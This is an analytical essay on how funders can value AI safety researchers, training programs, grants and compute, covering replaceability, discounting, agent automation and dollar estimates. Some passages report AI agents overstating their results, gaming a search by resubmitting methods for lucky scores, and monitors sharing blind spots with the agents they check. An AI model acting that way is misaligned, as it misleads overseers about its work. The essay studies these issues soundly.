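When a new project wins a grant, it replaces the weakest project the funder would otherwise have paid for. The funder in the earlier example has $3 million and pays for projects that would reduce risk by 100, 80 and 60 units. If a trained researcher proposes a fourth project at the same price, worth 90 units, the funder drops the one worth 60, so the gain is 30 units. Comparing the new project with the one worth 80 would give a gain of only 10, which is too low because the funder still pays for that one.

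Funding a proposal worth 62 units would add only 2, and one worth 55 would not be funded. A training program that produces many researchers close to the funding bar therefore adds very little, even if all of them find funding. But when a funder has more money than good proposals, it doesn't have to drop one project to fund another, so the project worth 90 adds all 90, minus the value of whatever else the grantmakers would have done with their time. The shortage of good proposals that Coefficient Giving describes is therefore an argument for training, provided the people trained can write proposals above the bar.

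Mentors are also scarce, which limits what extra juniors add. If a mentor can supervise four people and already has four, a fifth applicant can only replace one of them, so the gain is the difference in quality between the two, even if there is money for more salaries. But if a program or grant produces one more person who can supervise four juniors, and good juniors are waiting, the field gains five people, the mentor and four juniors. A funder could therefore value an additional mentor at several times an additional junior, even if their own research were equally good.

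A trained person might also join an AI company to make its models more capable. 80,000 Hours argues that this risk usually can't be dismissed on the ground that the company would have hired another engineer anyway. It gives two reasons: the company may not have found anyone as good, and many moral theories forbid doing harm even if someone else would have done it.

Applying replaceability only to the harm is also inconsistent. Suppose a program brings ten people into AI, eight of whom join safety teams and two of whom do capability work. If each safety entrant adds 0.75 of a job and each capability entrant adds 0.5, the program adds six safety jobs and one capability job. It does net harm if a capability job does more than six times as much harm as a safety job does good. A funder who allows for displacement only in capabilities would set this threshold at eight. Even six may be too high,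 because the eight safety entrants also lead two others to leave safety work or not enter it, and some of those may take capability jobs.

Competition for staff also matters for grants. *Defensive Hiring* reports that when established firms spend more on research, fewer new firms start in the same industry, and that the relationship is stronger where the supply of researchers is less elastic. The pattern could also hold between large AI companies and new safety nonprofits. A new grant-funded organisation might then hire its first employees from other safety groups because it can't match the companies' pay.

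### When another funder would have paid

Money is replaceable in much the same way as people. Suppose a $1 million project would reduce risk by 100 units, and there is a 60 percent chance that a larger funder would pay for it if a donor didn't. It is tempting to credit the donor with 0.4 × 100 = 40 units. But if the larger funder would have paid, the donor's grant saves it $1 million, which it can spend on something else. If its bar is 60 units per million dollars, the donor's full contribution is:

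0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 60 = 76 units

This is the financial version of Ana's vacancy chain. The donor should compare the 76 units with what the same $1 million would achieve elsewhere. The donor's contribution drops back to 40 if the larger funder lacks the staff to spend what it saves, or spends it on a cause the donor doesn't care about.

Grants displace other money in some cases more than in others. Romer cites work by Scott Wallsten, who found that companies with grants from an American small-business research program seemed to use them in place of other funds, with little or no net increase in research. Josh Lerner found that companies in the same program grew faster than similar companies without grants, but the program had chosen them for their promise. Moretti and colleagues found that public money attracted private money. For a safety project, the most direct evidence is the applicant's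 other pending proposals and what happened to similar projects that a funder turned down.

Donors who think this way can also end up waiting for each other. If two donors each think the other will probably pay, both may hold back, and a project they both consider excellent gets no money. They can avoid this by telling each other their plans.

### Sharing credit with Shapley values

The counterfactual impacts of a group's members don't have to add up to what the group achieved. If a project worth 100 units needs $500,000 from each of two funders, it won't happen unless both contribute, so each has a counterfactual impact of 100 units and the total is 200. If either would have paid the full cost alone, each has a counterfactual impact of zero, ignoring what they do with the money they save, so the total is zero even though the project is still worth 100 units.

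The *Shapley value*, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, always divides the total exactly. It imagines the funders arriving one at a time, credits each with what their arrival adds, and averages over every possible order. For funders A and B, where v is the value that the named funders would produce by themselves:

A's share = ½ × v(A) + ½ × (v(A and B) − v(B))

| Situation | Counterfactual impact of A and B | Shapley values of A and B |
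|---|---|---|
| The project needs both | 100 and 100 | 50 and 50 |
| Either would pay alone | 0 and 0 | 50 and 50 |
| A alone could achieve 40, B alone 20, both together 100 | 80 and 60 | 60 and 40 |

Shapley values are useful for dividing credit after the fact, but they can lead to bad decisions. If B has firmly committed to pay the full cost, A gains nothing by paying too, although A's Shapley value would be 50. If the project needs money from both and B has already spent its half, A's $500,000 completes a project worth 100 units. A should pay even if it could get 70 units elsewhere, but it would refuse if it compared those 70 units with its Shapley value of 50.

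The Shapley value does better when neither funder has paid yet and each could get 70 units elsewhere. If each compares 100 with 70, both will fund the joint project and get 100 units in total, when they could have got 140 separately. The Shapley value avoids this mistake because each compares 50 with 70. A more careful counterfactual also avoids it. If A withdraws, B can use its own money to produce 70 units, so A's participation adds only 100 − 70 = 30 units, which is less than the 70 A could get elsewhere.

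Training programs and research grants can share credit for the same work. If a researcher needed both a fellowship and a later grant to produce 100 units of work, each funder can correctly say that the work wouldn't exist without them. A donor with another million dollars needs to know which of the two the next researcher is likely to lack. Funding another fellowship could add all 100 units if grantmakers have money but too few good applicants, but it may only add to the queue for grants if trained researchers are already waiting for them.

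## How delay and research automation change the value

A stipend for an undergraduate in 2026 pays for research that mostly happens in the 2030s, while a grant to an established researcher can pay for work that starts next month. The QARY model accounts for this difference by discounting later research by 20 percent a year (the *research discount rate*).

### Reasons for and against a high rate

The CAIS modellers chose 20 percent mainly because of how research topics grow. New topics in machine learning often grow exponentially at first, and someone who joins a field of three people can influence its direction far more than someone who joins a field of 300. The modellers reasoned that if interpretability had started a year earlier, it might now have 20 percent more researchers. They also thought 30 percent was plausible. This argument is strongest for new topics, because the fortieth person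 on an established topic has much less influence on its direction, however early they start.

Research reduces risk only if AI companies or governments can use it before they make the decisions that matter. If people lose control of an AI system in 2031, a dissertation finished in 2033 will be too late to help prevent it.

The opposite view is that later research is more valuable because it can study more capable systems. Some failures may not appear in today's models, and researchers may lack the concepts to understand them. Someone who thinks each year of waiting makes research 20 percent more valuable has a discount rate of −20 percent. The modellers replied that language models already show forms of deception and power-seeking, and that benchmarks and tests remain useful when model designs change. A fix tuned to one model seems less likely to stay useful.

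### What 20 percent a year does

At 20 percent, each year of delay multiplies the value of research by 0.8. Ten years of work starting now therefore count as

1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + … + 0.8⁹ = (1 − 0.8¹⁰) / 0.2 ≈ 4.5 years

A three-year delay roughly halves this (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). One year of work now is worth about six years of work done eight years from now (1/0.8⁸ ≈ 6), roughly when an undergraduate would finish a PhD. Even an endless career starting today would count as only five years of work now, and its first decade would provide almost 90 percent of that value.

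| Discount rate | Ten years starting now | Ten years starting in three years | Years of work in eight years' time that equal one now |
|---|---|---|---|
| −20% | 26 | 45 | 0.23 |
| 0% | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| 10% | 6.5 | 4.7 | 2.3 |
| 20% | 4.5 | 2.3 | 6 |
| 30% | 3.2 | 1.1 | 17 |

The professional programs keep the same order at every discount rate the modellers tried, but how they compare with the student programs depends on the rate. Suppose the undergraduate stipends lead to research with the same pattern over time as the professional programs, only eight years later. At 20 percent, the stipends produce 340 QARYs per $1 million, compared with 390 for the trojan detection prize and 3,300 for the conference workshop. The stipends would overtake the prize at 18 percent, but they would overtake the workshop only at about −6 percent.

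For a funder choosing between training and research grants, the more important comparison is with a year of an exceptional scientist's work, which produces 170 QARYs per $1 million. The stipends produce twice as much at a 20 percent annual discount rate, but if their research comes eight years later, the lead disappears at a rate of about 27 percent. The modellers considered a 30 percent rate plausible, so their model doesn't settle whether the stipends are better.

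### A deadline instead of a rate

A constant rate of 20 percent is also what a funder would use if research had a 20 percent chance each year of ceasing to matter. That would put the median deadline just over three years away, with an 11 percent chance that it is more than ten years away. Few people's beliefs have exactly this shape. Someone might think the next two years are fairly safe and the five after that are dangerous. Such a person can replace the constant rate with their own probabilities:

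value of a year's work = usefulness of the work × probability that the deadline comes later

Suppose the same money could pay an established researcher for the next three years or train someone who starts research in two years and continues for ten. The example below uses invented probabilities and counts every year of work before the deadline equally.

| Deadline | Probability | Useful years from the established researcher | Useful years from the trainee |
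|---|---|---|---|
| In 2 years | 25% | 2 | 0 |
| In 5 years | 35% | 3 | 3 |
| In 15 years | 40% | 3 | 10 |
| Expected value | | 2.75 | 5.05 |

The trainee looks better, but nearly 80 percent of the trainee's value comes from the 15-year case. If the trainee's work is half as good, the two options are about equal. If the probabilities then change to 40, 40 and 20 percent, the established researcher's value falls only slightly, to 2.6, while the trainee's quality-adjusted value drops to 1.6.

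In the first example, the trainee should be credited with 5.05 years of useful work before adjusting for quality. Using a single date for the deadline would give the wrong answer. The median deadline of five years would give three years of useful work, and the mean of 8.25 years would give 6.25.

This calculation can also account for the view that later work is more valuable. If work in the last two years before the deadline counts double, the established researcher's value rises to 3.25 and the trainee's to 5.75. The comparison hardly changes, because the doubling raises the established researcher's value if the deadline is near and the trainee's if it is five years away.

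### Substitutes and complements

Human research could also lose value before any catastrophe if AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) become able to do it. Agents are *substitutes* for a researcher when they can do the same work, and a funder should then pay the researcher no more than the agents would cost. They are *complements* when they make the researcher's remaining work more valuable.

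Suppose a project takes one researcher 90 hours of coding and experiments and 10 hours of choosing the question and judging the results. If agents take over the 90 hours, the researcher can complete ten projects in the time one used to take, but someone who could only do the coding and experiments is no longer needed. If checking the agents' work takes another 30 hours per project, each project takes 40 hours of the researcher's time, and the researcher completes only 2.5 times as many projects as before. The value of a human researcher therefore depends on which parts of the work agents can do and how hard their work is to check.

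OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46 percent of the research tasks staff gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. The agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent at writing the code that serves models to users.

OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, and some used up to $23,000 (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). Over 250 working days, the median comes to $600,000, more than the QARY model's $500,000 for a scientist's year. OpenAI presumably pays less than list prices. A nonprofit that has to pay them could spend more on a researcher's agents than on the researcher, and a grant that covers only a salary would leave its recipient much less productive than a counterpart at OpenAI.

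Agents do worse when they have to come up with the central idea. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested whether models could invent a training technique as good as a recently published one they had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15 percent of the published method's gain, despite using thousands of dollars of GPU time on experiments, and the models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models, which already knew about the method, did better but didn't fully solve the task. The test covers only one technique, so it can't show how often agents would succeed at invention in general.

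*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes a similar test with two unpublished papers. Agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing power to answer each paper's main question. They did all the engineering without help, but each paper's authors rejected the result. Models can also fall short on more ordinary work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the organisation's standard for employees.

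These limits may not last long. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warn that AI R&D abilities are getting harder to measure. Someone who starts a two-year training program now will graduate into a field that uses AI agents nobody has tested yet.

### Agents that do alignment research

Agents have already done well on some alignment problems. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, had them work on training a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements, which resembles people supervising AI systems smarter than themselves. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents reached 0.97 in five days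 for about $18,000.

The result didn't fully carry over to other settings. The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and coding, but another of their methods failed on coding. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on a production model, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise. They suspect that they didn't adapt the method properly, but people who prefer to wait for more capable models would expect this kind of failure.

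*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) compared agents with people more directly. The agents searched for training methods to reduce ten known problems in small models, including deception and sycophancy, without making the models much less capable. For seven of the problems, 28 safety researchers also proposed methods, each working for up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

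Agents cost about $4 an hour in model fees, while the researchers were paid $150 an hour. Five agents working for 6.4 hours would cost $128, excluding GPU costs, compared with up to $1,200 for one researcher's proposal. But the researchers couldn't test and improve their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which would score well by luck. Chen and colleagues therefore treat the experiment as evidence for a division of labour in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine those methods.

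Evidence is mixed on whether people should also supply the ideas. Starting the agents from human ideas didn't improve their results in this experiment, but *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) found that people were still pivotal in the ideas phase when the task was to create a benchmark. Both findings can be true if agents search well once someone has defined success but still need help defining it. Wen and colleagues expect the main bottleneck to move from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations.

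### Why checking may still need people

Many important questions in alignment have no benchmark. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers can't measure whether a very capable system is safe by deploying it and waiting to see if it causes a disaster. They have to use indirect evidence, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and judge what the results imply. These judgements are often wrong, and training agents to win human approval can teach them to make the mistakes reviewers are least likely to notice.

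Combining the evidence is also difficult. Suppose three tests each have a 10 percent chance of missing a dangerous model. All three will miss it 0.1 percent of the time if their errors are independent, but 10 percent of the time if they share the same flaw. Agents that run on the same model are more likely to share flaws, so a person who notices that three reassuring results depend on one bad assumption could be worth more than many additional experiments.

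Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods their agents proposed, or 2.4 percent. Most of it was resubmitting the same method in the hope of a luckier score. Having a person check each method for an hour at $150 an hour would have cost about $240,000. The researchers instead used an AI monitor, which makes large searches affordable, but it ran on the same model as the agents. Bowkis and colleagues would expect the two to share some blind spots.

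Human researchers still may not remain valuable, because people also make systematic errors and agents may eventually become better at the hardest judgements. But as Bowkis and colleagues describe, it would be hard to tell when agents had become better, which is a reason to keep people who can check the work even after agents appear to need no help.

### Buying computing power instead of people

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, measures safety research by the computing power an AI company gives it, not by the number of researchers. The company divides its computing power between making models more capable, making them safer and serving customers. In the starting case, these get 50, 5 and 45 percent. The period of danger begins when AI can automate coding and ends 18 months later, when it surpasses top human experts. The company can delay any stage of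 progress by at most 12 months, because a rival could otherwise overtake it.

Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces all later risk. Half of the learning in the starting case requires no dedicated computing power, because the company also learns from studying the models it has deployed. The other half grows with the square root of the share s of computing power that safety receives:

speed of learning = ½ + ½ × √(s / 5%)

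Learning therefore speeds up by only about 21 percent when the share doubles from 5 to 10 percent, and by 50 percent when the share quadruples.

Gan then lets the company take computing power from customers, up to the equivalent of about two months of average service during the dangerous period. That would allow a constant safety share of almost 15 percent. With more of the safety work done early, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent in a more optimistic version. In both versions, the total risk accumulated over the period falls by roughly half. Early work helps more because it reduces the risk at every later stage.

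These figures follow from assumed inputs and aren't forecasts. The 75 percent comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan set the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would reduce that 75 percent to 40 percent. The model also assumes that the danger ends after the 18 months and that safety knowledge doesn't become outdated. A donor can't buy 10 percent of a leading company's computing power, so the model is more relevant to a regulator, or to a donor who funds policy work toward a rule that sets that share aside.

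The model's most important limitation here is that it doesn't include researchers. Leaving them out is reasonable if agents can do most of the work, or if the company already has safety staff who are short of computing power. But if the shortage is of people who can design evaluations and interpret the results, more computing power would produce less than the formula implies.

### What to pay for now

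Funding the training of juniors has become riskier, because much of their value depends on the deadline being far away and they usually start with the coding and experiments that agents are learning to do. Programs that help experienced machine learning researchers switch to safety within months avoid much of the delay. For beginners, it makes sense to teach evaluation design and how to check agents' work. They may still need to run some experiments by hand, even when agents could run them for less, since that is how many researchers learn to judge results. A funder who thinks a distant deadline is fairly likely should continue to train some beginners, because they contribute most in that case.

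Established researchers can start before any of the deadlines in the example, and they are more likely to have the judgement that agents lack. But there are few of them, and hiring one away from another safety group may add little. A funder can often increase the output of those already in the field by paying for research managers and agents that free up their time.

Computing power can help existing researchers immediately, but the same money may buy more research later. At a discount rate of 20 percent, waiting a year is worthwhile if a dollar will then buy at least 25 percent more research. OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks in seven months, so research could easily become that much cheaper for tasks they still do badly. Gan finds that safety work should come early, partly because learning in the model depends on safety's share of computing power and not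 on the amount, which removes this reason to wait. A funder could pay now for experiments that agents already do well and for researchers who are short of computing power, while keeping some money in reserve for better agents. It can't keep a senior researcher's time in reserve, because a year spent on other work can't be recovered.

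## What one more researcher is worth

Estimates of the value of one more alignment researcher range from about $100,000 to about $2 billion. Part of this spread comes from disagreement about how dangerous AI is and how much research helps, but most of it comes from people pricing different things.

### The microdoom estimate

A *microdoom* is a one-in-a-million reduction in the probability of an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety*, a short forum post from 2023, used this unit to estimate the effect of one more career. In its main model, risk falls with the logarithm of the number of people in the field. The simplest curve of this kind is

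R(N) = A × ln(1 + N) / ln(1 + M)

where N is the current workforce, M is an ideal workforce, and A is how far the ideal workforce would reduce the risk. The post uses 350 people, an ideal of 100,000 and a reduction of 20 percentage points. One more person then adds

0.2 × ln(352/351) / ln(100,001) ≈ 0.000049

or about 49 microdooms. For a large field this is very close to A / (N × ln M), so the value of one more person is inversely proportional to the number already there.

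| Workforce | Microdooms averted by one more career |
|---|---|
| 350 (the post's figure) | 49 |
| 1,100 (McAleese's count for 2025) | 16 |
| 2,000 | 9 |
| 5,000 | 3.5 |

At 25 percent growth a year, the field would go from 1,100 people to 5,000 in about seven years, so the lower rows would apply for much of the career of someone who starts now. The ideal size matters much less. Raising it from 100,000 to 10 million only lowers the original 49 to 35.

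The post also gives a linear version, in which going from 350 people to 10,000 would cut risk by 10 percentage points. Each person then averts about 10 microdooms, however many others there are. This is higher than the logarithmic estimate once there are more than roughly 1,700 people.

A third version assumes that the existing 350 people reduce risk by 10 points in total and that their impact follows a Pareto distribution, with 10 percent of them producing 90 percent of the reduction. The median is 31 microdooms and the mean is 286. The mean is the total reduction divided by 350 people, not the value of adding one more. For a field of that size, the logarithmic curve gives a similar average, 291, but a marginal value of 49, about a sixth as much. If newcomers today averted 16 microdooms on average and their impact were as unequal as the Pareto version assumes, the median newcomer would avert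 fewer than two.

The post concludes that one more professional averts at least one microdoom in every version. This agreement is weak evidence, because all three versions begin with a guess that safety work can remove 10 or 20 percentage points of risk. Someone who puts the total risk at 5 percent can't use those inputs. The logarithmic curve also implies, though nobody has evidence for it, that the first person to work on AI safety cut the risk by 1.2 points and that 350 people had already achieved half of what 100,000 could.

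Commenters also said that some safety work may increase risk or waste better researchers' time, and that a newcomer may displace someone else when funding or supervision is short. None of the three versions accounts for these possibilities.

The post converts microdooms to money by multiplying one millionth by the 8 billion people alive, which gives 8,000 lives. It values each life at $5,000, roughly what GiveWell's top charities spend to save one, so a microdoom is worth $40 million. A career is then worth about $2 billion at 49 microdooms and about $630 million at 16.

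### A deliberately sceptical calculation

Hazem (2026), in *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?*, tried to find a lower bound. A first-year university student choosing a career, Hazem asked how much a new graduate would have to donate to GiveWell's charities to match the good done by going into safety research. The inputs were meant to be modest:

- AI has a 0.75 percent chance of causing a catastrophe.
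- The student graduates in 2029 and has 3.6 working years before the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), after which human research no longer matters.
- Beginners produce 30 percent as much as an average researcher in their first two years and 70 percent in the next two, so 3.6 years count as 1.7. The whole field produces about 15,000 researcher-years.
- Each doubling of cumulative research removes 5 percent of the remaining risk.
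- Only 30 percent of the work would not have happened anyway.
- About 90 billion lives are at stake, most of them future ones.
- GiveWell's charities save a life for $4,000.

The result is $13.6 million for the career. Hazem also discounts the donations, because AGI might soon save the same people anyway or kill them. A donated dollar keeps about 74 percent of its value, so matching the career would take $18.4 million in donations, or $5.1 million a year. Multiplying the listed inputs gives only about half of the $13.6 million, though the spreadsheet has further components.

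Of all the inputs, Hazem was least confident in the 5 percent. It comes from a reader's comment under Taylor's *Expected impact of a career in AI safety under different opinions* (2022), which suggested 5 to 10 percent. The logarithmic microdoom model happens to contain a similar guess, with each doubling of the workforce removing 1.2 percentage points, or about 5 percent of a 25 percent risk.

Even so, the student averts only about 0.06 microdooms before the adjustment for replaceability, compared with 16 in the microdoom model. Assuming a risk of 0.75 percent instead of 25 percent accounts for a factor of 33 in the difference. Most of the rest comes from counting the newcomer as 1.7 researcher-years out of 15,000 instead of one person out of 1,100.

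The dollar figure stays high mainly because it includes the value to future generations. If we counted only the 8 billion people alive today, the career would be worth about $1.2 million and the matching donation would be about $450,000 a year. So $5.1 million is not a lower bound for a donor who gives little weight to people who don't exist yet.

In May 2026, a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety pointed out two errors. Hazem had attributed the 0.75 percent to the group, whose 2022 estimate was 25 percent, and had cited a January 2026 AGI forecast that doesn't exist. Hazem, who had used an AI model to find sources, couldn't say where the 0.75 percent came from and thought other numbers were probably wrong too. The post now carries a warning that it only illustrates what a set of sceptical assumptions implies. Replacing 0.75 percent with 25 percent would raise the value of the career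 to about $450 million.

The calculation also leaves out the possibility of harm. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime advocate of alignment research, commented that the hard part is making one's impact positive, because useless work distracts others and exaggerated results create false hope. Michael Dickens thought much past safety research had done harm by making AI easier to commercialise. Hazem suggested modelling this as a 10 percent chance that research raises risk by as much as it would otherwise reduce it. That lowers the expected value of a career by only 20 percent, but a 40 percent chance would lower it by 80 percent, and a 50 percent chance would reduce it to zero.

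### What a whole society would pay

Economists have asked how much a country should spend to reduce AI's existential risk, but not who would do the work. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the $10 million that American agencies use as the value of a life when they set safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year of GDP per head.

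Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, get a similarly large figure. They calculate how much of everyone's yearly consumption a social planner would give up to swap a future with risky AI for one that is certain to go well. Even with very low estimates of the risk, the planner would give up at least 10 percent.

Willingness to pay doesn't determine how much to spend, because the spending may not work. In Jones's model, the best share s of GDP satisfies

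s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V

Here δ is the risk, V is the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption, and η is the percentage by which risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. With δ = 1 percent, V = 180 and η = 0.01, the right-hand side is 1.8 percent. In the full model, the best amount to spend is 15.8 percent of GDP a year in the main case and 8.1 percent on average across 10 million simulations. The best amount is zero in a third of the simulations, because the risk is too small or too hard to reduce. Gilson (2026) puts 1 percent of American GDP at more than $310 billion a year, about 170 times Manifund's estimate of AI safety funding in 2026.

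The 15.8 percent figure is hard to reconcile with the model's inputs. Spending at that rate for ten years would cost each American about $134,000, and Jones calculates that it would lower the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. At $10 million per life, that reduction is worth only about $33,000. The model seems to count ten years of spending as one year's when comparing it with the value of life. The $100,000 figure doesn't have this problem, so it is safer to rely on than the shares of GDP.

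The $100,000 is the value per person of removing the whole risk by any means, not the value of a researcher. For 340 million Americans it comes to $34 trillion, or $3.4 billion per microdoom. To value a researcher, a funder would have to multiply this by the number of microdooms the researcher averts. A researcher who averts 16 would be worth $54 billion, and one who averts 0.02, as Hazem's inputs imply after adjusting for replaceability, would be worth $68 million. Jones's work therefore supports the case for larger public budgets, but a donor can't use it to choose between a fellowship and a research grant.

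The dollar value placed on a life also changes the answer. When Impatient_Longtermist (2025) presented the estimate to other donors in *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, a reader objected that charities can save a life for about $5,000, a two-thousandth of the $10 million Jones used. Impatient_Longtermist agreed, but thought the paper was written to persuade policymakers, who already use figures like Jones's. A government that would otherwise spend the money on road safety can reasonably use the higher figure, while a donor who would otherwise buy bednets should use the lower one.

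### What people in the field say

Scott Alexander, a blogger who also makes grants, asked readers with experience of alignment to compare different ways of helping. For *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking*, he kept 50 of 61 responses and dropped the rest, mostly for failing a comprehension check. He used a researcher as the unit of comparison because a dollar means different things to people who manage very different sums. The unit was one extra technical alignment researcher graduating from a program like MATS, "at the center, not the margin".

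One of the goods was $1 million for a capable grantmaker who shared the respondent's values. The median answer made a researcher worth $125,000, so the million was worth eight researchers. Other exchange rates follow from comparisons that readers made using the published medians:

| Good | Worth in researchers | At $125,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| Typical policy staff member | 0.7 | $90,000 |
| AI journalist | 1.2 | $150,000 |
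| Maker of good explanatory videos | 2 | $250,000 |
| Technical academic | 5 | $625,000 |
| Exceptional policy staff member | 15 | $1.9 million |
| Five-point improvement in a large AI company's policies | 20 | $2.5 million |
| Five-point improvement in US AI policy | 65 | $8.1 million |

Respondents also valued a new American think tank much more highly than one at the United Nations, which surprised a reader who thought a UN think tank would be the first of its kind.

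The phrase "at the center, not the margin" limits what a funder can conclude, because it refers to the value of a typical graduate, while a donor who expands a program pays for people it would otherwise have turned away. One commenter noted that $100,000, the figure Alexander rounded to, was four to five times the cost of adding a person to a MATS cohort. Another replied that the extra graduate is worse than the typical one, and that other people have often already paid for much of a fellow's preparation. The first commenter thought the extra fellow was worth at least 80 percent as much, because mentors look for different things and rarely compete for the same applicants. Research ability is hard to predict, which supports this view but doesn't address the earlier costs.

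The sharpest dispute was over the low value given to improving US AI policy. A critic thought it absurd to value this about the same as giving a grantmaker another $8.1 million, when the US can bind every leading lab. A defender replied that the most influential think tanks ask for only $2 million to $5 million, so $8 million might buy a policy improvement of that size.

The answer depends heavily on what "five points" means. Alexander defined it as moving the centre of the range of possible policies from the 50th to 55th percentile of good outcomes, by each respondent's own standard. After reading this definition, one participant said they would probably take the 32.5 video makers, because they saw little difference between policies within those percentiles. Someone who thinks most policies have similar effects will place little value on the change, even if they think the best possible policy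 would prevent a catastrophe.

Another survey, in February 2026, also suggests that the field's leaders put more weight on policy. Before a summit on existential risk, 59 attendees gave answers they were willing to make public. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 was 25 percent. Each could choose three kinds of work that most needed significantly more resources, and they favoured advocacy and governance. Only 15 percent chose technical safety research, which came tenth out of 14 options.

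The attendees broadly agreed that the field lacks talent more than money. The two answers are compatible if the scarcest people are those who can run policy organisations, supervise others or found new groups. But critics pointed out that the organisers had invited people with similar views and recommended essays on some of the same topics beforehand. The survey also asked about shares of resources, so it doesn't give a dollar value for a researcher.

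### What employers say

Employers have given much higher figures than Alexander's respondents. 80,000 Hours' *2018 talent gaps survey* (2018) asked leaders of effective-altruist organisations how much money would make up for a recent employee stopping all work for three years. The median answer was $450,000 for a junior employee and $3 million for a senior one, up from $250,000 and $1 million the year before.

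Eighteen people answered a more relevant question, about how much Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, should pay to add someone able to get a technical safety job at OpenAI, DeepMind or the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The median answer was $2.5 million, with a tenth of answers below $350,000 and a tenth above $8.2 million. The median was the same for someone able to get a senior AI-related security job in the US government, but the mean was $11.8 million, compared with $3.3 million for the researcher. The mean was higher evidently because a few respondents thought the government official could be worth tens of millions.

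80,000 Hours warned readers not to rely on these numbers. Many answers were quick guesses, and some respondents may have remembered the previous year's results. Respondents may also have imagined different uses for the money. For example, taking $2.5 million from this year's AI safety grants is a larger sacrifice than taking it from a foundation's last and least useful grant.

Organisations that say an employee is worth millions to them also turn good applicants away. 80,000 Hours' *Many EA orgs say they place a lot of financial value ...* (2018) explains that leaders were valuing people they had already found, trained and come to trust. A new hire takes up senior staff time and may not work out, and a small organisation can absorb only a few at once. The organisation may also have no good use for more donations, so it would give up a large sum to keep someone even without valuing that person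 especially highly. 80,000 Hours' *Why do some organisations say their recent hires are worth so much?* (2019) still takes the answers as evidence that leaders value recent hires very highly, perhaps at six figures a year or more.

Newer evidence comes from the 2024 survey by Rethink Priorities, though it isn't specific to AI safety. The averages depend on the comparison:

| Comparison | Junior | Senior |
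|---|---|---|
| First choice instead of second choice | $89,000 | $455,000 |
| First choice instead of an empty post | $272,000 | $1,450,000 |
| A person like this joining the community for life | $2,038,000 | $7,308,000 |

To add up to the lifetime figure, a junior recruit would have to fill 23 jobs that would otherwise go to a second choice, or seven or eight that would otherwise stay empty. Some of the difference may be real, since a new person can start a chain of vacancies that benefits other organisations, and juniors become senior. But respondents told Rethink Priorities that they found the questions difficult, so confusion may explain part of it. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review from spring 2026, found that the only available sources on the field's hiring needs were often outdated or unreliable.

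### Why the figures differ so much

| Estimate | What the money would otherwise buy | Value of one researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Microdoom model, 350 people | Lives saved at $5,000 each | $2 billion |
| Microdoom model, 1,100 people | Lives saved at $5,000 each | $630 million |
| Hazem | Lives saved at $4,000 each | $13.6 million |
| 80,000 Hours, 2018 | Open Philanthropy's other grants | $2.5 million |
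| Rethink Priorities, 2024, junior recruit | A major funder's other grants | $2 million |
| Alexander | An AI safety grantmaker's other grants | $125,000 |

The $2 billion is what global health charities would need to save as many lives as the researcher is expected to save. Alexander's $125,000 is what a good grantmaker would need to do as much for AI safety as the researcher. Someone could believe both figures if they think AI safety grants do about 16,000 times as much good per dollar as bednets.

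Hazem's result compares doing safety research with donating to GiveWell, but it is easy to misread. McAleese, whose count of the field supplied the figure of 1,100, first took the result as a reason to do safety research rather than fund it, before another reader pointed out the error.

A funder choosing between training programs and research grants needs the lower kind of figure, because both options use the AI safety budget. The higher kind could help someone deciding between AI safety and global health.

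The two kinds of figure can also be checked against each other. If a researcher averts 16 microdooms and is worth $125,000 in grants, those grants avert a microdoom for about $8,000, or save a living person for $1. That is far below the $16 to $12,000 per life estimated in an older model cited under *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety*. At $8,000 per microdoom, the $1.85 billion expected for 2026 would cut risk by 23 percentage points in one year, more than the 20 points the microdoom model gives for an ideal workforce of 100,000.

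Salaries explain part of the contradiction, because a program that trains a researcher doesn't pay for the researcher's later work. If a career costs a further $1.5 million in pay and overheads, 16 microdooms cost about $1.6 million, or roughly $100,000 each, and the 2026 budget would reduce risk by a little under two percentage points. That is still a large reduction for one year of grants, so 16 microdooms is probably too high an estimate for a typical newcomer.

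The $125,000 is probably also out of date. Alexander ran the survey around the time of MATS's sixth cohort, when the field had much less money. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* reports that dozens of philanthropists now hope to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety and governance over the next several years. If that money lowers the funding bar enough that an extra dollar achieves half as much as it did then, the same researcher would be worth $250,000.

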